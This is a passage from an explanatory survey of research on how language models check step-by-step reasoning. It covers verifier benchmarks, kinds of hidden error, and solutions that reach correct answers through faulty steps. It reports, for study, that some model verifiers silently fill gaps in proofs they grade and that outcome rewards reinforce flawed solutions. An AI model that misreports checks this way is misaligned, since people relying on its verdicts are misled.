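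*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports omissions of this kind in proofs by leading models. Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases by whether a whole number was odd or even, then left out part of the even case. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at one point and treated them as equal everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, used as a verifier, accepted both steps.

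A verifier may notice an omission but not treat it as serious. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes model judges that identify a fatal flaw in a university-level proof and still award generous partial credit. In one case, GPT-5.2 Pro recognised that a proof needed the graph to be connected but never stated that assumption.

### Judging a step requires its premises

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) examines an olympiad proof in which an early result states that a set $S$ can't contain both a number $d$ and its negative $-d$. A later step treats this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in $S$ have the same sign. This doesn't follow, because the set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the early result but contains both a positive and a negative number. To catch the mistake, a reader has to know which earlier result the step uses and compare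 its exact wording with what the step assumes.

Barkallah and colleagues make mistakes in a proof easier to notice by having a model rewrite the proof as separate blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A verifier then checks whether each block's argument holds given its stated premises. This worked better than grading each original step, either in isolation or with the full solution as context.

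Because steps depend on each other, one mistake by the verifier can also lead to many more. In one sample from *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), an automatic system misjudged an early statement and then wrongly marked many later steps that depended on it. Conversely, a step that follows correctly from a false premise passes any check that assumes the premise is true.

### Later text can change the verdict, and feedback comes last

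Suppose a model working on the coat problem writes: "The fall takes off 20 dollars, so the price is 80 again. No, the fall applies to 100 dollars, so the price is 75." A verifier that judges the first sentence alone will report an error, even though the model corrects it in the next sentence. Long reasoning contains many such false starts. *OPV* (Wu, Kong et al., 2025) therefore has a model condense the reasoning to the steps that support the answer, and only those steps are checked. This saves work, but the model could omit or correct an error while condensing, and the verifier would then not see it.

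The outcome reward gives little help in finding mistakes in intermediate steps because it comes only at the end. A reward of zero doesn't identify the faulty step, and a response can contain a faulty step and still receive a reward of one.

### Simple tasks: BIG-Bench Mistake

Measuring how well models find errors requires solutions in which the errors are already marked. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 write 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle. People without special expertise marked the first mistake in solutions to four of them, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. The human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.979 to 0.998 (1 is perfect agreement). The best model, GPT-4, found the exact step of the first mistake, or correctly reported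 that there was none, only 52.9 per cent of the time.

von Recum and colleagues later ran the test on reasoning models. Their GPT-4 figures match the simplest of Tyen and colleagues' three prompts, which shows the whole solution and asks for the faulty step. The table adds GPT-4's best score on each task with any of the three prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Task | GPT-4, simplest prompt | GPT-4, best prompt | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
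|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 44.3 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

The newer models are clearly better than GPT-4 at finding errors in arithmetic, where GPT-4 scored no higher than 44 per cent with any prompt. On shuffled objects, most of their apparent lead disappears when GPT-4 reasons about each step separately. Training on reasoning doesn't always help. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored only 25.0 per cent on logical deduction, below GPT-4 with the simplest prompt.

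Word sorting is still difficult. In one example, the model has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step correctly puts "credulity" before "phone" and "phone" before "ponderosa", but omits "hypochlorite". The final answer has all four words in the correct order. Omissions like this may be one reason for the low scores. Length alone can't explain the low scores, since o3 does much better on the bracket solutions, which are about twice as long.

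### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* applied the test to mathematics. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, generated its 3,400 solutions to problems from four existing collections. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for each of the other three collections. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first faulty step in each solution, with the help of a reference solution.

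Many solutions with correct answers turned out to contain a faulty step:

| Problem set | Correct-answer solutions with a faulty step (%) |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8 |

The rise is not due to weaker models, because Zheng and colleagues left the weakest ones out of the two hardest sets. The share also rose with difficulty for the individual models. The exact percentages are less certain, because the annotators could not agree on about 30 per cent of the solutions they examined, and the benchmark excludes those.

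The main score combines two rates. Let $a$ be the share of sound solutions that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the first faulty step. The score, which later papers call balanced F1, is their harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A verifier that accepts everything has $b=0$ and scores zero. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and the reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained to estimate whether a step leads to a correct answer, scored 31.5. Another process reward model of similar size, trained on human labels for individual steps, scored 56.5. Part of the gap between these two probably comes from what they were trained to predict, although they also started from different base models.

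Newer models score close to the maximum on the easier part of this test. Wu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, voting over eight attempts, correctly judged whether a solution contained an error 96.2 per cent of the time. When it also had to name the exact faulty step, its accuracy was 84.7 per cent. On their own set of about 2,200 condensed solutions from stronger models, the figures were 75.6 and 57.9 per cent. They attribute the drop to subtler errors by newer models, but the set was probably also harder because they mainly sent experts solutions on which their verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

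### Hard2Verify and proofs by stronger models

*Hard2Verify*, published in October 2025, uses 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to these problems. Human experts labelled 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect in more than 500 hours of work. They also marked a step incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake, even when its own reasoning was valid, so the solutions contain fewer than 780 separate mistakes.

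Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on these steps. GPT-5 reached a balanced F1 of 85.8, gpt-oss-120b 74.6 and Llama-3.3-70B only 18.4. The published scores imply that the Llama model accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps but caught only 10 per cent of the incorrect ones. Other weak verifiers also marked nearly every step correct. A verifier that marked every step correct would be right 58 per cent of the time, because that share of the steps is correct.

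Newer models catch more errors if they get several attempts. Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times and counted a step as faulty if any run flagged it. With this rule, ordinary checking and their block method both found about 90 per cent of the incorrect steps, but the block method raised 28 per cent fewer false alarms per proof.

They also tested both methods on 100 research papers whose revision notes listed 109 errors that the authors had corrected. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40 per cent of these errors.

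Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They had noticed that the first slip in a proof is often harmless, so their experts read to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. They also checked whether a verifier that rejected an invalid proof had the right reason. These are percentages:

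| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Of the invalid proofs it accepted, 66 per cent contained faulty reasoning and 22 per cent had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. When it wrote proofs itself, only 2 per cent of its failures were structural, so a model can usually avoid a kind of error in its own work and still miss it in someone else's.

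Errors are also hard to find outside mathematics. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logical and scientific reasoning, GPT-5.5 found the error in only 25.7 per cent of faulty deductive solutions and accepted just 56.0 per cent of correct ones.

### Experts disagree too

All these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but annotators agree less on difficult mathematics than on simple puzzles, where their agreement is near-perfect. The first three annotators chose the same step for only 47.8 per cent of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions kept in *ProcessBench*, but they agreed on 80.1 per cent of the solutions without errors. Some of this gap is expected, because annotators can place an error at many different steps but can report no error in only one way.

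In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, pairs of graders agreed 93.7 per cent of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7 per cent of the time on whether the logic was incorrect. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues put errors into olympiad solutions and had two experts grade them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58 per cent of the time and were within one point 85 per cent of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

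Graders can differ over how serious a gap is. *GTBench* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over its graph-theory proofs to different views of partial credit. But graders also miss errors. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), disagreements between teaching assistants often arose because one of them had overlooked a mistake. Some of a verifier's apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors that the annotators missed.

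### Verifier strictness

A verifier can fail by accepting faulty steps or by rejecting sound ones. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 often rejected valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict about conventional omissions or notation. Zhou and colleagues call a verifier's general tendency to accept or reject steps its *strictness*, and found a way to adjust it without retraining the model.

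Written checks often seemed to justify a verdict that the verifier had already reached. If so, the verifier's internal activity should contain a sign of the verdict before it writes the check. This activity was recorded at the paragraph break just before the verifier discusses a step.

For each of 500 faulty solutions, they had the verifier write 16 checks. They kept the solutions for which some checks found the error and others accepted everything. Then they subtracted the average activity before a false acceptance, $\bar h_{\text{FA}}$, from the average before a correct rejection, $\bar h_{\text{TR}}$:

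$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar h_{\text{TR}} - \bar h_{\text{FA}}.$$

Adding this direction at the paragraph breaks made verifiers stricter. With it, Qwen3-8B recalculated the expression that it had wrongly accepted as $x+44$ and got $x+59$, so it was evidently able to do the arithmetic. But the same adjustment also made verifiers reject sound solutions more often. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by first estimating whether the whole solution was correct, then making the verifier stricter or more lenient accordingly.

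The method selects errors that the verifier already catches some of the time, so it shows that strictness causes some misses but can't show how many errors the model is unable to catch.

### Is the limit ability or the prompt?

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) studied this question by changing the instructions. They compared four smaller open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on expert-graded olympiad proofs. The smaller models were at most about 10 points less accurate, averaged over valid and invalid proofs, but much less consistent when they judged the same proof again.

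When gpt-oss-120b accepted a bad proof, it had often either copied the flawed reasoning or supplied the missing argument itself without mentioning the gap. The researchers used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to search for prompts that would prevent this. One resulting prompt tells the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial, so the model's tendency to fill gaps helps it find them.

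With 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120b found 137 of the 140 errors (135 according to the paper's introduction). With the strictest single prompt, it found 108. This is good evidence that the model can recognise most of these errors, but it overstates how reliably the model would do so in practice, because the search optimised the prompts on the same 140 proofs. GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors in those proofs, and the researchers checked 15 of its annotations.

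The count also includes any error that at least one prompt caught. Suppose each of 12 independent checks has a 30 per cent chance of catching an error and a 5 per cent chance of flagging a sound proof. At least one check will catch the error 99 per cent of the time, but at least one will also flag a sound proof 46 per cent of the time. If rejection requires a majority of the checks, sound proofs are almost never rejected, but errors are caught only 4 per cent of the time.

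Naik and colleagues therefore designed a second set of 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least 8. On one of the three collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent, about the same as that of the larger models.

Pandit and colleagues found that the effect of asking for a verdict on every step, instead of asking directly for the first faulty step, depends on the model. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 for finding the first error from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. More thinking helped gpt-oss-120b, whose step-level score rose from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over many low-effort checks made almost no difference for the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

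Repeated checking can miss errors. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), people examined 150 proofs that had passed all eight of a model's checks and found substantive errors in 7.5 per cent of them. Among proofs that had failed one of the eight checks, 30.2 per cent had substantive errors.

The verifier's ability also matters, especially for advanced work. Kong and colleagues compared eleven models on doctoral-level problems and found that those that wrote better proofs were generally better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. So prompting and strictness seem to explain many of the misses on competition problems, while detecting the errors that remain in research papers after eight runs is more likely to require knowledge or skill that the verifier lacks.

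Training can make a model better at checking without making it larger. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on expert labels and rewarded it for giving the right reasons as well as the right verdict. They also added repaired proofs to the training data so that it would not learn to reject everything. On 94 proofs it had not seen, its balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 79.1, and to 82.1 when a proof had to pass eight separate checks, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. However, the verifier may have trained on other proofs of the same problems.

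## How can every step be correct and the answer still be wrong?

A chain of reasoning must end in a correct answer if it meets four conditions:

1. Its premises are true. These are the facts it takes from the problem and anything it brings in from outside.
2. Each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps, and every term keeps its meaning.
3. The chain covers every case that the question requires.
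4. The submitted answer is the conclusion of the chain, and it answers the question asked.

If the premises are true and each step follows from the premises and earlier steps, then every step is true, including the conclusion. But a true conclusion can still be a wrong answer if it is incomplete or answers a different question. A chain of true steps can also fail by never reaching a conclusion.

### A false premise

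Suppose a model working on the coat problem writes "The new price is 90 dollars." It then calculates that 25 per cent of 90 is 22.50, that 90 − 22.50 = 67.50 and that 80 − 67.50 = 12.50. The answer should be 5. Only the first step, the price of 90 dollars, is wrong, and the arithmetic in the other three is correct.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls the sentence about 90 dollars a *native error*, because the fault lies in the step itself. It calls each later step an *accumulation error*, meaning a valid step with at least one incorrect premise. This category is slightly wider than carried errors, because it also includes steps that are true. For example, the conclusion that the coat is cheaper than at the start is true, but it is drawn from the false price of 67.50 dollars.

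To find such errors, they link each step $s_i$ to its premises $P_i$, a set of earlier steps with two properties. A reader can check $s_i$ from $P_i$ alone, and can no longer do so if any member of $P_i$ is missing. If $F$ is 1 when a step is checkable and 0 when it isn't,

$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1, \qquad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i.$$

The step that gives 12.50, for example, has only the step about 67.50 as a premise, since the 80 comes from the problem.

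The method first has a language model read the chain up to each step and list the earlier steps that step relies on, which are its premises. The model then checks the step on its own for mathematical errors, and checks whether it is consistent with its premises without seeing the rest of the chain. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and premises and marks every step that passed both checks but has a faulty premise.

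Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on solutions that a small Llama model wrote for problems from four mathematics collections. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. The researchers inspected 71 samples and found problems with the error labels in 5 of them. Llama 3.1 70B found more than 96 per cent of the premises in each collection. The table shows the percentage of steps that each of two models classified correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

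| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The program finds accumulation errors by following links, so the large gain on them doesn't require better judgement from the model. But the model has to catch the native error first. If it accepts "The new price is 90 dollars", the program won't mark the three steps that depend on that price. The smaller gain on native errors is better evidence that irrelevant text makes errors harder to see.

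The method also produces more false alarms. On solutions to MATH problems that ended in the right answer, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2 to 77.9 per cent when it was given only the premises. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the losses from false alarms on this collection outweighed the gains. These models date from 2024, but the idea is still in use. The block method of Barkallah and colleagues also checks each part of a proof against stated premises, and it reduced false alarms with a much newer model.

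### A term that changes its meaning

Now suppose the model writes: "25 per cent of the price is 20 dollars. The price is now 100 dollars, and it falls by 25 per cent of the price. So it falls by 20 dollars, to 80." The model concludes that the price hasn't changed.

The first sentence is true if "the price" means the starting price, $P = 80$, and the second is true if it means the price after the rise, $N = 100$. The model has shown that $0.25P = 20$ and that the price falls by $0.25N$. To conclude that the price falls by 20 dollars, it would need $0.25N = 20$, but $0.25N$ is 25. The last step doesn't follow, though it seems to because the same words appear in both sentences. Logicians call this mistake equivocation.

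A similar drift occurs when a model has to combine facts from several documents, a task called multi-hop question answering. *THOR* (Ling, Xu and Sun, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In a *frame shift*, the model starts pursuing sub-questions that don't belong to the problem. In an *anchor shift*, the sub-question may be reasonable, but the reasoning has moved to another person or thing. For example, a model asked where a film director's mother was born might look up the director's own birthplace.

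THOR reduces this drift by storing each intermediate result in a labelled slot that also records what type of thing the result should be. In the coat problem, "price at the start" and "price after the rise" would be separate slots. Removing the slots lowered the system's score on a difficult set of questions by 19.9 points. The researchers' measure of anchor shift is crude because it tests only whether the retrieved text mentions the entity in the sub-question. A text about both the director and the mother would pass even if the model confused them. Their main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, so the measured rates may not apply to current models.

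### A missing case

If the problem is to solve $x^2 = 9$, a model may write that $3 \times 3 = 9$, so 3 works, and answer 3. Each step is correct, but the answer is incomplete because −3 also works. If the problem had asked for a positive solution, the same answer would have been complete. A reader therefore has to compare the reasoning with the question to find the error.

Proofs by cases have the same weakness. To prove $q$ from "$p_1$ or $p_2$", we need to show that $p_1$ and $p_2$ each imply $q$. If we prove only the first, everything we have written may be true while $q$ is false. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a proof in which a DeepSeek model showed that $p_1$ implies $q$ and that $p_2$ leads to a contradiction, then concluded $q$. The argument is valid because the second case can't occur, but the proof-checking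 program rejected it because $q$ wasn't the conclusion of both cases. When models outlined proofs in advance, missing details were more common than outright logical errors.

Model judges easily accept a proof with a missing case if they treat it as what *QEDBENCH* calls a "bag of valid mathematical statements". One proof in that study relied on a construction that failed completely whenever the number $q$ was smaller than the number $p$. Counting the proof's valid statements doesn't reveal that part of the theorem is unproved.

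### The right answer to another question

In the coat problem, a model can also calculate the final price correctly and then write "Answer: 75." The coat does cost 75 dollars, but the question was how much less it costs than at the start.

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm et al., 2026) measured how often this and related failures occur. The paper calls a response *locally sound* ($L = 1$) if the evidence and the preceding steps support every substantive step. A response is *globally sufficient* ($G = 1$) if the reasoning pursues what the question asks for ($A = 1$) and establishes the submitted answer ($C = 1$). Each variable is otherwise 0, so $G = A \times C$. A response falls into the *local-global gap* when $L = 1$ and $G = 0$.

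The researchers started with 1,300 multi-hop questions and kept the 866 for which the supplied documents supported exactly one answer, so that they would not mistake missing or contradictory evidence for faulty reasoning. Two Qwen3 models and a Ministral model each answered every question, giving 2,598 responses. Two people labelled each response independently, and another person settled any disagreement. The two disagreed on at least one label in almost a third of the responses, so these judgements were not always obvious.

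They found 145 responses in the gap, including some from every combination of model and question set. These were 7.0 per cent of the locally sound responses and 46.3 per cent of the globally insufficient ones. They fell into three groups:

- In 51 cases, the reasoning pursued the wrong target.
- In 25 cases, it had the right target but was incomplete.
- In 69 cases, it established the correct answer, but the model submitted a different one.

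Qwen3-8B was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It correctly wrote that Norman Jewison, born in 1926, directed *Moonstruck*, that Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, directed *Please Give*, and that Jewison was therefore born first. It then answered *Please Give*. The mistake came after the reasoning was complete, so more evidence or further reasoning would not have helped.

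Of the study's 484 wrong answers, 132 (27 per cent) came from responses in the gap, where every step was sound but the reasoning had a global fault. Another 153 had both an unsupported step and a global fault. The remaining 199 were globally sufficient, which under these definitions means that at least one step was unsupported. Unsupported steps therefore played a part in most wrong answers in this sample.

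Chu and colleagues next tested three programs that check whether the evidence supports a response. They also used language models as two narrower judges. The alignment judge compared the reasoning with the question, and the closure judge compared the reasoning with the submitted answer. Neither judge saw the evidence. The table shows the percentage of failures each checker or judge detected when it could flag at most 5 per cent of reliable responses. For the evidence checkers, it gives the best result in each row.

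| Failure | Cases | Best evidence checker | Alignment judge | Closure judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 51 | 11.8 | 66.7 | 13.7 |
| Incomplete reasoning | 25 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| Answer differs from reasoning | 69 | 10.1 | 17.4 | 56.5 |
| All cases in the gap | 145 | 11.0 | 42.1 | 42.8 |
| At least one unsupported step | 539 | 40.8 | 51.8 | 13.7 |

As expected, the evidence checkers caught at most 11 per cent of these responses, because every step in them had support. Comparing the reasoning with the question or the answer catches many more. But the alignment judge also flagged over half of the responses with unsupported steps, and the study's figures imply that only about a quarter of those had the wrong target. The judge apparently flags responses for other signs of bad reasoning too.

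Stronger models also choose the wrong goal. Kong and colleagues classified the failed proofs of GPT-5.5 and a much weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. GPT-5.5 made 26 reasoning errors, such as false claims or unjustified leaps, compared with 81 for the weaker model. But it made nearly as many strategy-level errors, in which a model misinterprets the problem or pursues the wrong objective. GPT-5.5 made 41 of these, or 43.6 per cent of its failures, compared with 48 for the weaker model. This category includes more than answering the wrong question, and these proofs may also contain false steps. Still, the comparison suggests that stronger models improve much more at individual steps than at choosing the right goal.

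### Training a model to connect question, reasoning and answer

Chu and colleagues propose E-Closure, a training method that uses pairs of examples in which one thing changes and something else must change in response. If the evidence gave Jewison's birth year as 1970, the step that reports it would have to change. If the question were which director was born last, the reasoning would need a different target. If the reasoning led to the other film, the submitted answer would have to change too.

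Ordinary training on correct examples teaches the model to produce each response. E-Closure adds a penalty when the model doesn't sufficiently prefer the right version over its counterpart. Write $\ell(z \mid u)$ for the average log-probability per token that the model gives to output $z$ after input $u$. For an original pair $(u, z)$ and an altered pair $(u', z')$, training pushes both of these differences above 0.5:

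$$\ell(z \mid u) - \ell(z' \mid u), \qquad \ell(z' \mid u') - \ell(z \mid u').$$

A model that always preferred the same film would satisfy at most one of these requirements.

Averaged over three models and three question sets, E-Closure reached 92.8 per cent accuracy, and 89.0 per cent of its responses were both locally sound and globally sufficient. Its gap rate was 6.2 per cent of all responses, compared with 10.4 to 11.6 per cent for the other training methods. (GPT-5.6 Sol made these judgements, following the guidelines written for the human annotators.)

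However, the untrained models had a gap rate of only 5.4 per cent, partly because they produced fewer locally sound responses, and only those can fall into the gap. The published figures imply that about 7.2 per cent of locally sound responses fell into the gap before training, compared with 6.5 per cent with E-Closure and nearly 12 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. So E-Closure made many more responses locally sound but only slightly reduced the share of them that fell into the gap.

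### True steps that lead nowhere

A chain can be true from beginning to end and still become less likely to succeed. In practice a policy has a limited number of tokens, so the value of a prefix also depends on how many are left. If the limit is $B$ and the model has written $t$ tokens,

$$V(s) = \Pr(\text{the model gives the correct answer within } B - t \text{ more tokens} \mid s).$$

Suppose a model needs 200 tokens to solve the coat problem and has 300. If it first writes 150 tokens of true remarks about winter clothing, those remarks together reduce the value to zero, because only 150 tokens remain.

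The choice of method can have a similar effect. To add the numbers from 1 to 1,000, a model could make 500 pairs that each add up to 1,001 and get 500,500 with one multiplication. Or it could start with 1 + 2 = 3, then add 3, then 4, and so on. If it gets each addition right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will get all 999 additions right only about 37 per cent of the time. It may also reach the token limit before it finishes. The step "1 + 2 = 3" is correct, and a program that never makes mistakes could safely start with it, but it commits this model to a method that will probably fail.

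*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text a small model, Qwen3-8B, generates on lines of reasoning that can't succeed. The tasks were logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 4, 10 and 10, one solution is $(10 \times 10 - 4) \div 4$. A model that starts with 10 + 10 = 20 has calculated correctly, but no combination of 20, 4 and 4 gives 24. *ARBOR* calls such a state *dead*. The model can still backtrack and try something else, so the value of the whole prefix isn't zero, but the detour uses up tokens.

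In ARBOR, a language model translates each step into a formal operation, and a program tracks the resulting states and calculates whether a correct solution is still reachable. A state is dead if it isn't. Steps in dead states with no detected failure of their own took up 43 per cent of the tokens in chains that reached an answer, and 56 per cent in chains that ran out of tokens. On the logic puzzles, the shares were 25 and 58 per cent.

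Some of these tokens were useful, since solving a puzzle often requires trying options that fail. Some of the steps may also have been false, because a state can be dead because of an earlier error. But obvious failures such as repetition explain little of the problem. Li and colleagues estimated that recovering the tokens used in every detected failure would have allowed only 2 per cent of the unfinished chains to finish. They could make this estimate only for the 441 chains where another attempt at the same problem had finished. They also found that 17.7 per cent of failing chains had contained a complete correct solution, which the model then abandoned or failed to submit.

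*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) notes that a solution that hits the token limit before stating an answer counts as wrong, even if the model has made no mistake. A larger token budget doesn't always help. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that, on competition problems from AIME, additional tokens did not help chains that were failing to settle on an answer. It suggests early commitment to a strategy as one possible cause.

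Some researchers therefore assess whether a step is useful separately from whether it is correct. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) divides correct steps into redundant ones, mechanical ones such as routine algebra, and useful ones that advance the solution. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a formal test for logic problems, which counts a valid step as novel if it isn't a tautology, doesn't repeat a premise and doesn't already follow from the accepted steps. This test excludes repetition but still allows irrelevant steps, such as calculating the price of seven coats after finding that the coat costs 75 dollars.

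Discouraging every step that seems to add nothing would be a mistake. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that models may need trivial or repetitive steps to find a correct solution, and that training should reward progress towards the answer instead of the correctness of each step. However, in a worked example from *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026), hesitation and repeated checks sharply lowered the estimated chance of success.

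### Different definitions of a correct step

Researchers disagree about how to label a valid step that follows a false one. Mukherjee and colleagues give it its own category. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a later step if it merely restates the current position, but marks it incorrect if it uses the false claim to advance the reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the question by discarding everything after the first error.

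*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines correctness so that a solution's answer is correct if and only if every step is correct. Under that definition, correct steps can't lead to a wrong answer. The paper also treats every step after an incorrect one as incorrect.

These rules give different counts for the same four-step solution to the coat problem, the one that starts from 90 dollars and ends with 12.50:

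| Source | Steps counted | Faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 4 | 1 native error and 3 accumulation errors |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 | 4 |
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | 1 | 1 |
| *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* | 4 | 4 |

Definitions of an error also differ for chains without a false premise. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels a step bad if it leads to a dead end, even if the step is true. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) counts only false claims as errors, so it is not an error to apply a principle correctly and then drop the approach, or to leave out a proof. Wu and colleagues accept a false step if the model properly corrects it later. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) separately scores whether a step is valid by itself, consistent with what came before, and an efficient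 next move.

Some of the disagreement about how often correct steps lead to wrong answers comes from these choices. *ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, 2026) defines "local" success as answering one question correctly and "global" success as answering every question in a dialogue correctly. Older models, including GPT-4, got 88 to 94 per cent of individual questions right but completed only 53 to 76 per cent of dialogues without a mistake. Every failed dialogue contains at least one wrong answer, so this gap is not directly comparable to the much smaller 7.0 per cent that Chu and colleagues found. Most of it follows from the formula $p^t$. With 92 per cent accuracy per question, a model would complete 78 per cent of three-question dialogues and 61 per cent of six-question ones.

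## How can wrong steps lead to a correct answer?

Suppose a model working on the coat problem writes "The new price is 90 dollars" and then "25 per cent of 90 dollars is 15 dollars." It subtracts 15 from 90, gets 75 and correctly answers that the coat costs 5 dollars less than at the start. The price after the rise is 10 dollars too low and the fall is 10 dollars too small, so the two errors cancel.

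A solution with a correct final answer and at least one faulty step is a *flawed positive*. An outcome reward gives this solution a 1, the same as the correct solution. If some of the model's other attempts failed, GRPO then raises the probability of everything in it, including the 90 and the 15.

Taken literally, the definition also covers solutions in which the model corrects its own mistake. Flawed positives made up about half of the correct answers to the hardest problems in *ProcessBench*.

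### Six kinds of flawed positive

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on outcome rewards. Four annotators examined its solutions to problems from four mathematics collections and sorted the faults into six kinds.

| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero (it turns out to be 2) | 34 |
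| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the two sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares the rule true for every $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | After confused working, suddenly writes the correct $x = 1003$ | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

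The errors in the coat example cancel by numerical coincidence. Some of these faults are much worse than others. One extra sentence would repair the division by $x$, but cancelling digits gives the wrong answer for almost every other fraction.

A single solution can contain several kinds of wrong steps. In one problem, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then proposed the correct pair, $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$, without deriving it. It checked this pair only for $n = 1$ and declared it a solution. Finally, it calculated $f(f(n))$ as $n^2$ instead of $n$, which made no difference to the answer.

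### Where do miracle steps come from?

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model could reach some answers without its written reasoning. To test this, they made it answer immediately and used beam search to list 64 likely answers. The correct answer was among the 64 for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the collection. It was among them for 83 per cent of problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of problems with other kinds of flawed positive.

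They consider memorisation a likely contributor. The model may have seen a problem and its answer before, and may recall the answer but not the derivation. Their case proceeds by elimination:

- The problems are not simply easy, because the model solves competition problems in fewer than 20 per cent of attempts even when it writes out its reasoning.
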